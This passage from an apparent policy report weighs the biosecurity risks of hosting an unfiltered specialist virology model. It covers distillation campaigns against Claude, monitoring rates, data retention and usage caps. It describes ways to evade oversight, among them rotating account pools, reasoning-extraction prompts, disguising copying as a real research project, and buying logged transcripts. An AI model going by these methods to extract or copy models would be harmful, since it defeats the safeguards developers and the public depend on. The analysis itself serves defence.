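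Anthropic's first risk report, published in February while the classifiers were still off, did not treat the feedback platforms as a source of risk. The company has since raised its assessment of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low". It also says the discovery makes it more likely that other unknown problems of this kind exist.

The failure is a good argument for filtering public models, because a wrong setting that switches off a classifier cannot restore virology the model never learned. An unfiltered specialist model lacks this second layer of protection. Its developer would also need raters who know enough virology to tell good answers from bad ones. The developer would have to vet these raters as carefully as its customers, or it would be giving the least supervised access to people with the most relevant skills.

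### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation began as a way to make models cheaper to run. According to Toner's (2026) testimony to the US Senate, Google researchers introduced it in 2015 for image and speech recognition, and developers now commonly use it to produce training data. It becomes a security problem when a company uses it to copy a rival's model without permission.

On September 8, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issued a joint advisory about such copying. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The targets included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to MeriTalk. CyberScoop quotes the agencies describing distillation as the core of these companies' AI strategy. The agencies also think the Chinese government probably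 knew about it (Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026)).

Anthropic attributes the largest campaign it has measured to operators affiliated with Alibaba. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. At the peak, over 3,500 fraudulent accounts sent nearly three million requests a day, or about 860 per account. Each request included a fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering, and Alibaba used the results to help train its Qwen models. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the operators quickly moved their traffic to another.

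The campaign targeted reasoning, coding and long tasks for AI agents, but it still matters for biology. In its own experiments, Anthropic found that distilling a frontier model can help another model gain dangerous biological abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little biology, because general reasoning carries over to other subjects. A company could therefore copy reasoning from the filtered public model and look for the missing virology elsewhere, perhaps in a few thousand answers from the specialist model.

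In the tests described earlier, Anthropic's defences against distillation, which condense and paraphrase the model's reasoning, clearly helped for coding and hacking but gave mixed results for biology. One likely reason is that much of what a copier wants in biology is in the answer itself, which a service still has to give to a virologist who asks for it. In a coding task, the service can hide how the model chose its next step.

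The defences also have practical problems. When Anthropic wrote *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the defences protected only Fable 5, and a bug had weakened the paraphrasing on one part of the service for a few days after the model's launch. In the report, Anthropic called the defences "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them. Anthropic caught one laboratory testing more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. Most of them failed, but the laboratory used the ones that worked in a larger attack.

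### Whether a small user base exposes copying

A campaign on Alibaba's scale would be obvious on a specialist service. If its operators had spread their 151 million exchanges over 1,000 vetted accounts, each account would have sent about 1,600 requests a day for three months. They also could not have replaced banned accounts by the thousand, because each new account would need the backing of an approved institution.

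A smaller campaign is harder to spot. The next table shows how long it takes to collect 10,000 transcripts, Anthropic's rough estimate of the minimum an attack needs, if each exchange counts as one transcript. The first three rows are invented.

| Accounts taking part | Transcripts per account per day | Time to collect 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 200 days |
| 10 | 50 | 20 days |
| 50 | 20 | 10 days |
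| 3,500, as at Alibaba's peak | About 860 | About 5 minutes |

Fifty questions a day is a lot for someone typing, but a laboratory that uses the model to analyse samples automatically could easily send that many. Ten such accounts at one institute might look like a productive research group, so the developer would have to judge the content of the questions. A scientist's questions usually follow from one another as a project develops, whereas someone building a training set would want to cover the whole subject. A copier who knew this could imitate a real project, although doing so would slow the copying.

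A small service can at least examine its traffic more closely. If 1,000 scientists each ask 20 questions a day, software can screen all 20,000, and a few trained reviewers can read several hundred of the most unusual. For comparison, the system that monitors how Anthropic's own staff use Claude passes about 50 cases a week to people for review. It checks some kinds of traffic in full and others at rates as low as 0.02%.

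Copying can also happen without the user's knowledge. SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought transcripts of conversations with Claude from data vendors. Outside apps or routing services that gave users access to Claude had logged the conversations and sold them. If a vetted virologist used the specialist model through similar software, the developer would see only ordinary research while a third party built a training set. Requiring everyone to use the developer's own interface would prevent this, but would also make automated work harder.

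The campaigns Anthropic has disrupted did not target its restricted models, but this is only mildly encouraging because copiers had easier options. Z.ai tried to copy Fable's hacking skills, gave up when the safeguards spoiled its results, and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because it judged their safeguards weaker. If every leading developer filtered its public models, a copier looking for hazardous biology could not switch to another public model so easily.

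### What hosting costs its users

A scientist who uses a hosted model has to send it their questions. In virology, these might include unpublished genetic sequences, vaccine plans or patient details, and the developer's systems have to process this information to answer.

Users also have to trust the host not to pass their questions on. Anthropic found that Moonshot had forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days, while the customers thought they were using Moonshot's own Kimi model. One customer, an engineer, revealed internal code and working passwords from several major Chinese companies. A laboratory running a model on its own machines would avoid this risk.

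The most contested issue is how long the developer keeps the conversations. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it required 30 days of retention for all traffic. This overrode earlier agreements to keep no record of some customers' queries, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*. Anthropic promised not to train on the data and to log any access by its staff. It says it wants to look for patterns of misuse, which requires comparing requests over time. Retention can also protect customers. Anthropic says it has caught several attackers who used a customer's stolen account or key against that customer, and could do so only by comparing many requests.

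Companies objected that they could not use sensitive information under these terms. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Anthropic began to back down in September, when it announced a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. OpenAI had announced a similar system the month before. Anthropic's version lets customers keep the monitoring records in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic is introducing the system in phases from autumn 2026, according to its page on the terms for these models.

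When software in Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards finds something suspicious, it alerts the customer, and nobody at Anthropic reads the alert (Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*). This could work well for a bank worried about a stolen password, but it is a poor fit for an unfiltered biology model, because the customer may be the one misusing it. A state institute pursuing a weapon would receive the warnings about its own staff, and a small university laboratory might have nobody to read them. A developer of such a model could reasonably insist on seeing the alerts itself, even if it left the full conversations with the customer.

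Keeping records also creates a security risk, since they could contain the knowledge that the filter removed from the public model. In the earlier example, a service for 1,000 scientists sent out at most 600 megabytes a day. Thirty days of answers at that rate would come to 18 gigabytes, many times the size of the papers that O'Brien and colleagues used in their fine-tuning attacks. Most of the answers would be routine, but a thief could pick out the sensitive ones. Storing each customer's records separately would limit how much a thief could take in one break-in.

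A 30-day retention period may also be too short. A biological project can take years, and a user who asked one revealing question every two months would never have two of them on record at once. Anthropic could investigate the eleven-month gap on its feedback platforms only because it still had the transcripts. Deleting them after 30 days would have destroyed the evidence from most of that period.

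Hosting also makes users dependent on the developer's decisions. Anthropic abruptly withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026, soon after its launch (Willing, 2026, in *Fable 5's Double Exposure*). The model is available again, but a public health laboratory cut off from its specialist model during an outbreak could lose valuable time. An ordinary outage would have the same effect while it lasted.

A developer could reduce this risk by running the specialist at a second site, but that site would need its own copy of the weights, which thieves could also target. A cheaper precaution is to let users fall back on the filtered public model, which should be good enough for many of their tasks. The developer could also promise notice before withdrawing the model and keep old versions running so that researchers can repeat their experiments, although each old version is another set of unfiltered weights to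 guard.

Users of a hosted model can't be fully independent of its developer, whatever the developer promises. The power to cut off dangerous customers also lets the developer cut off legitimate ones, by mistake or in a dispute over terms. Letting customers appeal to an outside panel might help with disputes. Classified work on isolated networks can't use a model hosted on the developer's servers, so some institutions will still need a local copy.

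### Ending a failure and undoing it

Anthropic stopped the misuse of Mythos Preview in 90 minutes by closing the path the intruders were using. Meta could do nothing comparable after the LLaMA leak, and this difference is the strongest argument for hosting.

But a provider that ends a hosted failure cannot recall the answers it has already given, or any model trained on them. Even if Anthropic bans every account linked to Alibaba, the Qwen models trained on Claude's answers will still exist.

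The damage therefore depends on how many answers the intruder collects before the developer notices. At 714 answers a day, an intruder would be well short of Anthropic's 10,000 after one day, but would have about 10,000 after two weeks and nearly 240,000 after eleven months. Anthropic took about two weeks to learn of the Mythos Preview access and eleven months to find the missing classifiers, so a developer cannot count on catching an intruder in a day.

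The developer can limit losses by capping how many answers each account may receive. With a cap of 50 a day, an intruder who would otherwise collect 10,000 answers in two weeks would get 700. A laboratory with a good reason to need more could ask for a higher limit. Unlike monitoring, the cap works before anyone has noticed the intruder. But the developer has to apply it to every route to the model, including those its staff and contractors use.
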